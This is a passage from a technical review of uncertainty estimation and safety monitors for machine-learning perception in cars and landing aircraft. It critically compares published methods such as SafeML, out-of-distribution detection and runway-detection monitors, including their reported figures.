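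Gerber and colleagues therefore tested five softer methods. A *random forest* averages the estimates of many trees, each built from a different random sample of the training data. The trees' thresholds differ, so the average changes in smaller steps. In a *fuzzy tree*, an input can belong partly to several branches. For example, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres might belong half to the "near" branch and half to the "middle" one. The estimate is the average over all the final regions the input reaches, weighted by its degree of membership in each. A *soft tree* does the same with a smooth S-shaped curve at each split. The other two methods average many fuzzy or soft trees.

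| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | What an engineer must trace for one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 | one path |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 | one path per tree |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 | up to 2ʰ paths in a tree of height *h* |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 | up to 2ʰ paths per tree |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 | up to 2ʰ paths |
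| Averaged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.00001 | 0.163 | up to 2ʰ paths per tree |

Random forests had the best total score, about 2% better than the single tree, and Gerber and colleagues call them the most promising method by this measure. The forests also softened the edges between regions the least. They are harder to interpret than a single tree because an engineer has to follow a path through every tree to explain one estimate. A fuzzy or soft tree of height 8 can involve 256 paths, and computing time grows with the number of paths. Gerber and colleagues recommend no method in general, and they consider forests unattractive for many uses because of their high unreliability and overconfidence.

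That objection is weaker than it appears from the table. An unspecificity of 0.00001 would mean that the soft tree's estimates separate right from wrong detections almost perfectly, which is implausible for a method with such a poor total score. More likely, the calculation grouped outputs with exactly the same estimate. A decision tree gives large groups of images the same estimate, but a soft tree gives nearly every image its own. A group of one image has an observed error rate of 0 or 1, so nearly the whole Brier score counts as unreliability. By this method, an estimator that gave 28% for every image, with tiny differences in the last decimal places, would be well calibrated but get an unreliability of 0.20 and an overconfidence of 0.15, higher than any in the study. Grouping similar estimates would give a fairer comparison. The total scores do not depend on the grouping, so the fuzzy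 and soft trees did perform worse.

Another drawback of softening for safety arguments is that the 99.99% no longer has a clear meaning. The bound for a single region is calculated from a count of errors in that region, but softening produces a weighted average of bounds from several regions, which is not calculated from such a count.

### Smooth estimates with an overall guarantee

Particle physicists have since smoothed the edges while keeping a guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for the scope as a whole. In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) worked with neural networks that replace slow calculations of particle collisions, and wanted ranges that contain the true value 68% of the time. Standard conformal prediction achieved this on average, but its ranges were too narrow at high energies, where data were sparse.

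The method used 100 extra cases in each of ten regions along the energy scale to calculate how much wider or narrower the ranges had to be. It then interpolated between the regions so that the correction changed gradually. Using the interpolated values directly would have broken the conformal guarantee, so the method treated the interpolation as a fixed part of the error score and calculated one final correction from 5,000 separate calibration cases. Because those cases did not influence the interpolation, they remained exchangeable with new ones.

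In testing, interval coverage stayed close to 68% along the energy scale until the data became too sparse to measure it, but this does not guarantee that coverage at each energy. Developers of a pedestrian detector could likewise smooth a tree and recalibrate it as a whole, but they would give up the separate bound for each region. They might also find it harder to obtain the extra cases, which Dubey and colleagues could compute. Interpolating along a second variable made the physicists' results worse, because the original network already handled that variable well and the interpolation mainly added noise.

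A developer could also withhold the estimate near an edge. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) adds an "undecided" zone around each split in trees that classify inputs. In one test, even the best possible classifier would have erred on 14% of cases, and two ways of setting the zones left about a third undecided. In two easier tests, the undecided share was 10 to 16 times the unavoidable error rate. Being close to a threshold is thus a poor sign that a case is truly uncertain, and withholding estimates for all such cases would greatly reduce coverage.

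Some boundaries between regions should stay sharp. If detection changes abruptly when the street lights come on, a gradual transition would make the estimates wrong on both sides of the change. Gerber and colleagues suggest treating such factors as categories, which their methods do not smooth.

### The limit at 25 metres

The largest jump would occur at the edge of the scope, 25 metres from the car. A pedestrian at 24.9 metres gets the estimate for the region, but at 25.1 metres a wrapper that enforced the limit would report an uncertainty of 100%. A car at 50 km/h would therefore have no usable estimate until 1.8 seconds before it reached the pedestrian.

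The softer trees cannot remove this jump because they average between regions with data, and there are no data beyond 25 metres. Dubey and colleagues found the same limit when they interpolated along two variables. Their interval coverage dropped above the energy of their last region.

The wrapper can still account for measurement error. Suppose the estimate inside the scope is 40% and the distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. At a measured 24.8 metres, the pedestrian has roughly a 16% chance of being beyond the limit (ignoring how common each distance is). The formula from the previous section gives 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.16, or about 50%. The estimate would be 70% at a measured 25 metres and about 90% at 25.2. It therefore rises gradually, but still reaches 100% within about half a metre of the limit.

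## Corrupted traffic signs: detecting departure from the training data

A GPS receiver can show that a car has left Germany, and a distance sensor can show that a pedestrian is more than 25 metres away. No comparable sensor exists for a dirty lens, an unusual kind of fog or a redesigned sign. To detect these departures, developers have to compare the component's input images with its training data.

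### A batch against the training data

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed a way to do this for any classifier:

1. During development, record how each feature of the training data is distributed within each class. A feature might be the brightness of an image or a value from inside the model.
2. During operation, collect inputs in a buffer until there are enough for a statistical comparison.
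3. Sort the buffered inputs by the class the model gave them, since nobody knows their true classes, and measure how far their distributions are from those in training.
4. If the distance is small, trust the model. If it exceeds a threshold, switch to another method or ask a person to take over.

Most of the distances SafeML offers compare cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases at or below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves. If 40% of the training images but 70% of the buffered ones have a brightness of 100 or less, and the gap is nowhere larger, the distance is 0.3. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, so it also depends on how far the values have moved.

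Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy, with mixed results. In one artificial dataset, the class depends on a combination of two features. A linear classifier's accuracy on this dataset averaged about 59% over ten test runs and was 51% in the worst, but estimates from the five distances based on cumulative distributions ranged from 76% to 99%. The estimates were probably too high because these distances are calculated one feature at a time, and neither feature separates the classes on its own.

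### Choosing the batch size and the threshold

The original method required the user to choose both the batch size and the threshold. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) set them using data from an autopilot that drove in a safe, moderate or dangerous style in CARLA, the driving simulator from the pedestrian study. A power analysis, which calculates how many cases a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size, gave 91 cases. A 30% safety margin raised this to about 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second.

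To set the threshold, they started from the distance between misclassified test cases and the training data, then raised it in small steps and counted true and false alarms. They treated a batch as bad only if the classifier got every case wrong, and compared such batches with ones that were 80% correct. They left out the batches in between, which are harder to judge. Even so, the balance of true and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous driving style than for the moderate one.

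DIN SPEC 92005, a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning, has since cited SafeML. But *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

### From a distance to an estimated error rate

The uncertainty wrapper needs a number, but a threshold gives only a yes or no, so Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) converted the distance into a value between 0 and 1 in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of labelled sign images, and a network with 99.6% accuracy on clean validation images.

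They randomly selected half of the test images and added artificial fog to 75% of these and artificial frost to 75%, so half of the selected images had both. Accuracy on the test set fell to 64%. They then built batches from these images with error rates that rose evenly from 0 to 1, measured each batch's distance from the training data, and fitted a curve relating distance to error rate. During operation, the system measures a new batch's distance and uses the curve to estimate its error rate.

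The distances work poorly on raw pixels, so Farhad and colleagues took 100 values from the network's last layer, condensed them into 11 components and averaged the distance over all 11. This average can hide a change in a single component. If the distance for one component rises by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the average rises by less than 0.05.

The paper's text describes the batches as mixtures of in-scope and out-of-scope images, but the algorithm sorts images by whether the network classified them correctly. It therefore estimates an expected error rate rather than the probability *o* that an input is outside the scope. Farhad and colleagues suggest using this estimate in the wrapper, which would count ordinary errors twice. If the network misclassifies 5% of in-scope images and the estimate for a clean batch is also 0.05, the wrapper's formula gives 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05, or nearly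 10%.

The paper also introduces a new way to set the batch size, which repeats the comparison on many random samples and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. On the driving data it gave 140 cases, about 50% more than the 91 from the earlier power analysis. Farhad and colleagues compare the 140 with the earlier 120, which included the safety margin, and take the closeness of the two as support for the method. For the traffic signs they used batches of 50.

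A continuous estimate worked better than a fixed threshold. When set to reject every batch with an estimate above 0.4, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version caught 123 bad batches with foggy or frosty images and missed 15. The older fixed thresholds, even after retuning, caught at most 10 bad batches and missed at least 100, whichever distance they used.

### How well the curve fits

Farhad and colleagues report how well the curves fit for only one distance, the Epps–Singleton distance, which compares Fourier transforms of the distributions. A logarithmic curve had an R² of 0.81 and a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.33, while an S-shaped curve had an R² of 0.62 and an RMSE of 0.34.

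On a scale from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.33 means that the estimate is typically wrong by a third of the scale. A batch with an estimate of 0.5 could easily have a true error rate of 0.2 or 0.8. The calibration batches had error rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. For such batches, an estimator that always returned 0.5 would have an RMSE of about 0.29, which is lower than the fitted curve's.

The R² of 0.81, which would indicate a good fit, is incompatible with the RMSE of 0.33. R² is the share of the variance that the curve explains, or 1 − RMSE²/variance. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so an RMSE of 0.33 allows an R² of at most 0.56. A different scale would not resolve the conflict. The squared RMSEs of the two curves differ by about 5%, so the unexplained shares of the variance should too, but the reported R² values leave 19% and 38% unexplained. At least one of the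 figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

Another error is in Equation 3, where the inequality for the lower limit points the wrong way. Farhad and colleagues explain that a distance below the smallest one in calibration should give an uncertainty of 0, and a distance above the largest should give 1. A developer who copied the printed formula would get 0 for every batch within the calibrated range.

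### Why a batch reveals little about one image

If the estimate for a batch of 50 images is 0.2, about ten of the answers are probably wrong. The estimate does not show which ones, but a car approaching a stop sign has to determine whether its answer for that particular sign is correct.

A single strange image also has little effect on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, because replacing one image in 50 changes the cumulative distribution of any feature, and therefore the distance, by at most 0.02. Buffering also delays detection. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres while it collects 120 frames, so when it enters a fog bank, most of the buffer still consists of clear images.

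*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to individual images, for automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A monitor compares the red, green and blue values of an image with those in the training data and flags the image if the test for any of the three colours gives a p-value of 0.01 or less. A probabilistic model then combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. If the monitor flags the image, the vehicle falls back on simpler cruise control.

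This removes the delay, but three tests at the 1% level can together flag up to 3% of familiar images. The distribution of colours also does not depend on where they are in the image, so an upside-down stop sign has exactly the same distribution as an upright one, and a redesigned sign in the same red and white could have nearly the same one. Other detectors, including some that Dario and colleagues discuss for runway images, score each image by its features instead.

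### Can developers justify a detection rate?

Kläs and colleagues name SafeML as an example of a scope check and recommend such detectors, but they object to using a detection rate for them in a safety calculation. Developers have representative data only from inside the scope, so they can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. Measuring how often it catches real departures would require a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, which doesn't exist. A GPS check is different because engineers know how it fails and can estimate how often. Kläs and colleagues see the more advanced detectors as a "last line of defense" that catches some of the problems developers have overlooked.

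Farhad and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, instead create the missing sample by corrupting images or leaving a class out of the training data. They also tested the estimate on corruptions that were not used in calibration, to see whether it still works. The table shows the range of results over six distances when they rejected every batch with an estimate above 0.5.

| Corruptions in the test | Batches rejected | Of these, wrongly rejected | Bad batches missed |
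|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 9–17 | 0–9 | 1–2 |
| Frost and snow | 10–20 | 6–14 | 1–4 |
| Motion blur and defocus blur | 13–23 | 5–17 | 0–1 |

The estimate caught almost all the bad batches with blurred images, although the calibration set contained no blur. But only about eight batches in that test were bad. Detecting all eight would support a detection rate of at least 69% at 95% confidence, and only 32% at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues use. The batches came from a sliding window, so they probably shared images, which further weakens the evidence. Between 38% and 74% of the rejections were false alarms.

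The test in Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* used whole datasets from other sources. A traffic-sign network received photographs of house numbers, and the uncertainty estimates for ten batches were between 0.88 and 1.00. These are close to the true error rate of 1.00, since a network that can only name traffic signs is always wrong about a house number.

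The results were less clear for a person detector trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. Ten batches from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, had estimates between 0.43 and 0.47, compared with at most 0.15 for familiar images. The threshold of 0.5 from the traffic-sign experiment, which Farhad and colleagues call arbitrary, would have accepted all ten. A threshold of 0.3 would have separated the datasets, but developers could know this only after seeing the Cityscapes results. Fraunhofer IESE gives no error rates for the person detector on these images, so it is unclear whether an estimate of 0.45 is too high or too low.

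### What learning theory allows

A better detector would not remove the objection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm that learns only from in-distribution data can succeed in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They also prove that detection can be impossible even without overlap, and conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere. Detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data, which fits the house numbers.

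*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many out-of-distribution sources, and nothing in the examples shows which one a detector will face. If a share α of inputs is out-of-distribution, no method can guarantee a rate of wrong verdicts (misses and false alarms together) below α(1 − α) in every case. Accepting every input gives a rate of α. In the stop-sign example, where α is 0.0005, the two rates differ by 0.00000025, so without further assumptions no detector can be guaranteed to do noticeably better than accepting every input.

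Assuming a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes detection easier. A detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. This rule rejects every unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the number of training examples grows. But developers have to know the distance in advance, and they cannot determine it from data inside the scope. For fog, there is probably no such gap, because fog thickens gradually from a haze like that in the training images to a density not found in them.

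### Departures that nobody chose

In the stop-sign calculation, *g* is the share of all out-of-scope cases that a check catches. It can be split by kind of departure:

*g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …,

where *w*ₖ is the share of out-of-scope cases of kind *k* and *g*ₖ is the detection rate for that kind. An experiment with simulated fog can supply the *g*ₖ for fog if the test is large enough and the simulated fog resembles real fog. It cannot supply *w*ₖ, which has to come from records or experts. For kinds that nobody has listed, the only safe value of *g*ₖ is 0, for the same reason that engineers assume certain failure outside the scope.

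Suppose fog and blur account for 30% of departures and the detector catches 90% of those. Engineers can then claim a *g* of 0.27, not 0.9. The GPS check, likewise, was credited only with detecting border crossings. Calibrating on simulated departures therefore answers the objection for the kinds developers have simulated, but does not justify a detection rate for all departures.

Testing on corruptions that were absent from calibration gives some reason to hope that the detector will catch others. But for a claim about new kinds of departure, the sample size is the number of kinds tested, not the number of batches. Even if a detector caught all 20 kinds tested, developers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of catching the next kind is at least 86%. That conclusion also assumes that the 20 kinds were drawn at random from everything vehicles encounter, whereas developers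 choose from corruptions that someone has already thought of.

Developers who can simulate a departure realistically can often extend the scope to include it, as they could with French signs. A measured detection rate is most useful where more training would not help. For example, no network can read a sign completely hidden by dense fog, but a monitor can still detect the fog.

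## Runway detection: what each kind of boundary gains and costs

A check that rejects unusual inputs makes a component more reliable only if the component is wrong more often on those inputs than on others. Dario and colleagues tested this on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They compared three monitors, which respectively check for departures from the operational design domain (ODD), the training data, and the model scope, which is the set of inputs the network gets right.

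The network, a small version of YOLOv5, draws a box around each runway it detects. In a complete landing system, later stages would find the runway's corners inside the box and calculate the aircraft's position from them. Dario and colleagues accept a box only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together; the pedestrian study required 25%. An image counts as wrong if the network misses even one runway or draws one extra box.

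### The landing cone

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines the ODD as a cone in front of the runway. The cone's reference point is the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the start of the runway.

| Quantity | Allowed range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | distance to the aiming point, measured along the ground |
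| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | steepness of the line down to the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | deviation to either side of the runway's centreline |
| Yaw | ±10° | heading relative to the runway |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | nose slightly down to level |
| Roll | ±10° | sideways tilt |

At 3 nautical miles, the cone is about 780 metres wide and 155 metres high. The ODD also requires clear daylight, standard runway markings and a fully visible runway. The aircraft may be inside only one runway's cone, because a detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use.

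The images come from *LARD* (2023), a public dataset whose developers started from a landing cone of this kind, but only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) lie inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest before training. If they had relied on the dataset's stated purpose, more than a third of the training images would have been outside the ODD.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original dataset for unrealistic approaches and redraws the cone. The new cone is narrower from side to side but allows steeper descents and, far from the runway, a roll of up to 30°. An aircraft rolled 20° at 5 kilometres from the runway is outside the old cone but can be inside the new one, so a monitor's coverage depends on which cone the engineers choose.

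The same coordinates can correspond to slightly different positions relative to the runway in different simulators and satellite maps, so an image near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one source and outside it in another. Bougacha and colleagues therefore add a band around the cone for borderline positions.

### How the three monitors work

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges and does not use the image. In a real aircraft, these measurements would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The dataset contains no weather records, so the monitor checks only the cone and cannot detect fog, even though fog is outside the stated ODD.

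The OOD monitor uses only the image, from which it calculates brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values lies in an extreme tail of its distribution, for example the outermost 1%. Unlike the original SafeML, it evaluates each image separately.

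The model-scope monitor examines values from inside the network:

1. During development, record the values in the last layer before the output for every runway the network detects in the training images.
2. Keep only the values that belong to correct detections.
3. Sort them into groups of similar values and record the range of each value within each group. Geometrically, this draws a box around each group.
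4. During operation, reject a detection if its values do not fit inside any of these boxes.

The second step follows a recommendation by Guérin and colleagues. One of their image classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images are often outliers, and including them makes the boxes much larger. Across 54 tests, a monitor of this type caught an average of 75% of errors with these images included and 77% without them. About 68% of its rejections were justified in both cases.

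The monitors work in series. An image goes to the network only if the ODD and OOD monitors accept it, and the model-scope monitor then checks the result.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures that compare a system's future safety and success with and without a monitor. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all the test images:

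- *Safety gain* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. Coverage is 1 minus the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost. The error rate among accepted images is the residual hazard divided by coverage.

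The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other three and do not appear in the paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
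| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% |

### Half the hazard, almost the same error rate

The three monitors together cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105, but the error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

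Residual hazard equals coverage multiplied by the error rate among accepted images, so a monitor can lower it just by accepting fewer images. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random, the same share as the three monitors reject, would lower the residual hazard to about 0.120 and leave the error rate at 20.2%. About 85% of the monitors' reduction therefore comes from accepting fewer images.

In the same comparison, the network was wrong on about 447 of the 2,212 images. The ODD monitor rejected about 102 of these, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 92. The OOD monitor rejected 91, compared with 85 for random rejection. Chance could easily explain both differences. The model-scope monitor rejected 88, compared with 47 for random rejection, so it clearly does better than chance, although 62% of its rejections were false alarms.

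Differences of a tenth of a percentage point in the last column are too small to be meaningful. With about 1,300 accepted images, sampling error alone is around one percentage point, and probably more because the test set contains many images of each runway.

### What the ODD monitor is for

The network was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the cone and 19.6% of those inside it. The ODD monitor is therefore nearly useless for finding errors, and it reduces coverage by a fifth.

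The stop-sign engineers would count the hazard differently, because they treat every output outside the scope as wrong. By their rule, the hazard without a monitor is 0.361, the sum of 0.205 for images outside the cone and 0.156 for errors inside it. The ODD monitor removes the whole 0.205 without reducing availability, since none of the answers it rejects counts as correct.

The measured 22.4% does not refute this rule, because it covers only the out-of-cone images in the dataset, and an aircraft that strays from its approach may see something quite different. The ODD monitor's main benefit is that it restricts the network to conditions for which the engineers have an error rate. In this test, the error rate was about the same on both sides of the boundary, but the engineers had to test both sides to learn this.

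### Empty outputs

The ODD also allows a much simpler check. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so if the network draws no box, it must be wrong.

Dario and colleagues report that the network found 78.1% of the runways and that 86.9% of its boxes were correct. For every 1,000 images, this gives 781 correct boxes, about 118 wrong ones and 219 missed runways. Even if each wrong box were in a different image with a missed runway, at least 101 images would have no box. Rejecting these images would give a safety gain of about 0.10, as much as the three monitors together, with no availability cost. The error rate among accepted images would fall to between 11% and 13%.

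The calculation is approximate because the reported figures do not quite agree. If the network missed 21.9% of the runways, it must have been wrong on at least 21.9% of the images, not 20.2%. Still, the model-scope monitor evidently accepts most empty outputs, since its safety gain is only 0.040. It checks the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when the output is empty.

This check works only because engineers know that a runway must be in view when the aircraft is inside the cone. It would not work for stop signs. Most street images contain none, so an empty output is usually right.

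### Which measure matters

For 1,000 images, the network without a monitor gives 202 wrong answers. With all three monitors, it gives 105 wrong answers and withholds 408 answers. Residual hazard is the right measure if the aircraft can safely do without those 408 answers, for example because the pilot is flying and uses the system only as an aid. In that case, the monitors roughly halve the number of dangerous outputs.

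Suppose instead that the landing system keeps taking images until it has a fixed number of answers. To get 1,000 answers, it now needs about 1,690 images, and 177 of the answers will be wrong instead of 202. The error rate among accepted images determines the risk here. This rate is also the relevant figure for an uncertainty estimate, because a controller that receives an answer needs the probability that the answer is wrong.

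Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make the same distinction with different terms. They call the error rate among accepted outputs the *selective risk* and consider it suitable for telling a patient how far to trust a diagnosis the system has already given. Residual hazard corresponds to their *generalized risk*, which they recommend for judging a system as a whole.

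But they compare methods by averaging generalized risk over all thresholds, from accepting everything to accepting nothing, rather than using a single setting, so that a method gains no advantage from rejecting more. In tests with 13 ways of scoring confidence, on five of the six datasets this average ranked the methods differently from the usual average of selective risk. The runway results give only one setting per monitor, with coverage between 59% and 89%, so ranking the monitors by residual hazard favours those that reject the most.

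Both measures treat images separately, which can hide how a rejection affects the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with various image faults, and the car stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor looked good when measured per image, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. A false alarm rate of 6.5% per image gives about a 50% chance of stopping the car within ten images, if the alarms are independent.

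A rejection can also be dangerous. In another of their examples, a drone looks for an emergency landing site, and if the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would land. It sometimes made the landing less safe by rejecting a good site.

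*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to capture such effects by replaying the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. For a runway detector, the result would depend on how close the aircraft is to the ground when a rejection occurs and what it does next.

### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images with brightness changes, fog, two kinds of blur and Gaussian pixel noise, each at three levels. These changes did not alter the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not detect them.

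The table shows some results for the other two monitors, calculated from the reported gains and costs. A monitor that rejected a given percentage of images at random would catch the same percentage of errors, so a monitor is useful only if the percentage of errors it catches is noticeably larger than the percentage of images it rejects.

| Images | Network wrong | OOD: images rejected | OOD: errors caught | Model scope: images rejected | Model scope: errors caught |
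|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 99.8% | 100% | 15% | 12% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% | 14% | 22% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Strong brightness change | 61% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 34% |

Under the mildest noise, the OOD monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. Noise adds fine detail everywhere, which probably pushes the edge and entropy values out of their usual ranges long before the runway becomes hard to see.

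Frosted blur had the opposite effect. At the medium level, the network's error rate nearly doubled, but the OOD monitor rejected about as many images as it had without any corruption, apparently because the blur leaves the four image properties almost unchanged. The monitor therefore rejects too many images under one corruption and too few under the other, and in both cases its rejection rate is a poor guide to how often the network is wrong.

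The model-scope monitor did worst under strong noise. It rejected 13% of the images but caught only 6% of the errors, so the error rate was higher among the images it accepted (89%) than among all images (82%). Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on corrupted images to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Empty outputs may explain why it did worse than chance. If strong noise prevents the network from finding any runway in most images, the monitor accepts those errors unchecked but can still reject the few correct detections.

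### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues had already argued that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. A monitor that rejects unusual inputs discards the model's correct answers on those inputs and accepts its errors on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic-sign model that failed to learn one sign, even though its developers had chosen the training settings with the best overall score.

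A better detector would not close this gap. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one using the known labels of 27 out-of-distribution datasets, and tested it with two neural networks on each. Some datasets contained objects of a kind the networks could not name, so their answers there were always wrong. This is the best case for the detector, but in most of these tests it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. In tests with altered images, such as brightened or blurred ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

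They conclude that researchers should evaluate monitors by the errors they catch, because a good score for detecting unusual images can give a false sense of safety and lead developers to choose the wrong monitor. Of the six monitors they compared, the one that was clearly best at catching errors did not stand out at detecting unusual images.

Using a model's internal values to monitor it does not guarantee a better result either. In an image-classification test by Guerin and colleagues that included images with altered brightness, the classifier was wrong on 32.5% of all images. A monitor based on the classifier's internal values rejected 22.8% of the images, but the classifier was wrong on 32.5% of those too, so the monitor did no better than rejecting images at random. A monitor based on a separate network lowered the error rate among accepted images to about 27%.

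Dario and colleagues keep the OOD monitor, although three of them also wrote the paper against relying on OOD detection. They argue that the three monitors complement one another because they guard against different threats. As evidence, they note that the combined safety gain of 0.097 is not far below the sum of the separate gains, 0.127.

That is weak evidence, because monitors that choose images at random also tend to catch different errors. Three independent random monitors with the same separate gains would have a combined gain of about 0.102. The error rates in the runway table do not support the argument for the OOD monitor either, because adding it to the other two leaves the error rate among accepted images at about 17.7% and lowers coverage from 72% to 59%.

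The case for the OOD monitor is stronger on corrupted images. Under strong noise, it removes the hazard completely, while the model-scope monitor leaves a residual hazard of 0.769. If the OOD monitor catches such images first, the model-scope monitor also runs only on images for which its internal values are more meaningful.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. However, the OOD monitor also rejects 15% of all uncorrupted images even though the network is right about them, and this loss of availability affects every flight. With limits that cut off the outermost 1% at each end, the monitor should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data, but it rejected 19% of the test images. Apparently, many images of ordinary runways fall outside these limits. Wider limits might avoid some of these false alarms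 and still catch strong noise, but mild corruptions would then pass more often. Dario and colleagues say that the availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Checking for the features the model uses

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026) defines the model scope by the presence of the features the network relies on, and its monitor applies that criterion.

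The network in this case locates the four corners of a runway. It divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. The researchers used dictionary learning to find 512 patterns, called *atoms*, and a combination of eight atoms can approximately reproduce the numbers for any patch. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, while others respond to the colours or textures of a particular simulator.

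To separate the two kinds, they compared how often each atom is active across four sources of runway images. An atom that is active about equally often in all four probably represents something about runways, so they call it *contentful*. They call the others *stylistic*. About 82% of the weight in the network's final stage falls on contentful atoms.

The monitor checks which atoms are active in an image and adds up their weights. No weight is negative, and the monitor rejects any image without active atoms, so it accepts an answer only on positive evidence. It uses only 34 of the 512 atoms, about 78% of them contentful. An engineer can see which expected features are missing, which a distance or an unusual brightness value would not show.

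The test measured how well the monitor distinguished image sections that contained a runway from sections of the same images with all four runway corners out of view. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen section with a runway scored higher than a randomly chosen section without one in 96% of comparisons.

This is much easier than detecting errors. A section without a runway has no correct answer, so the test resembles the best case for OOD detection, in which the network cannot be right. Images are harder when the runway is visible but the network misplaces its corners. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4, so some errors were much larger. The researchers warn that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, but they did not test whether the monitor rejects images that produce such errors.

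Some evidence also suggests that relying on the right features does not guarantee accuracy. A second network, trained from scratch, placed about 80% of its weight on contentful atoms, almost the same as the first, but its median error was 3.2 pixels. Some atoms may also be misclassified. If all four image sources show mostly clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as contentful, and the monitor might then treat good weather as evidence of a runway.

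## Helicopter weight: how the boundaries are chosen

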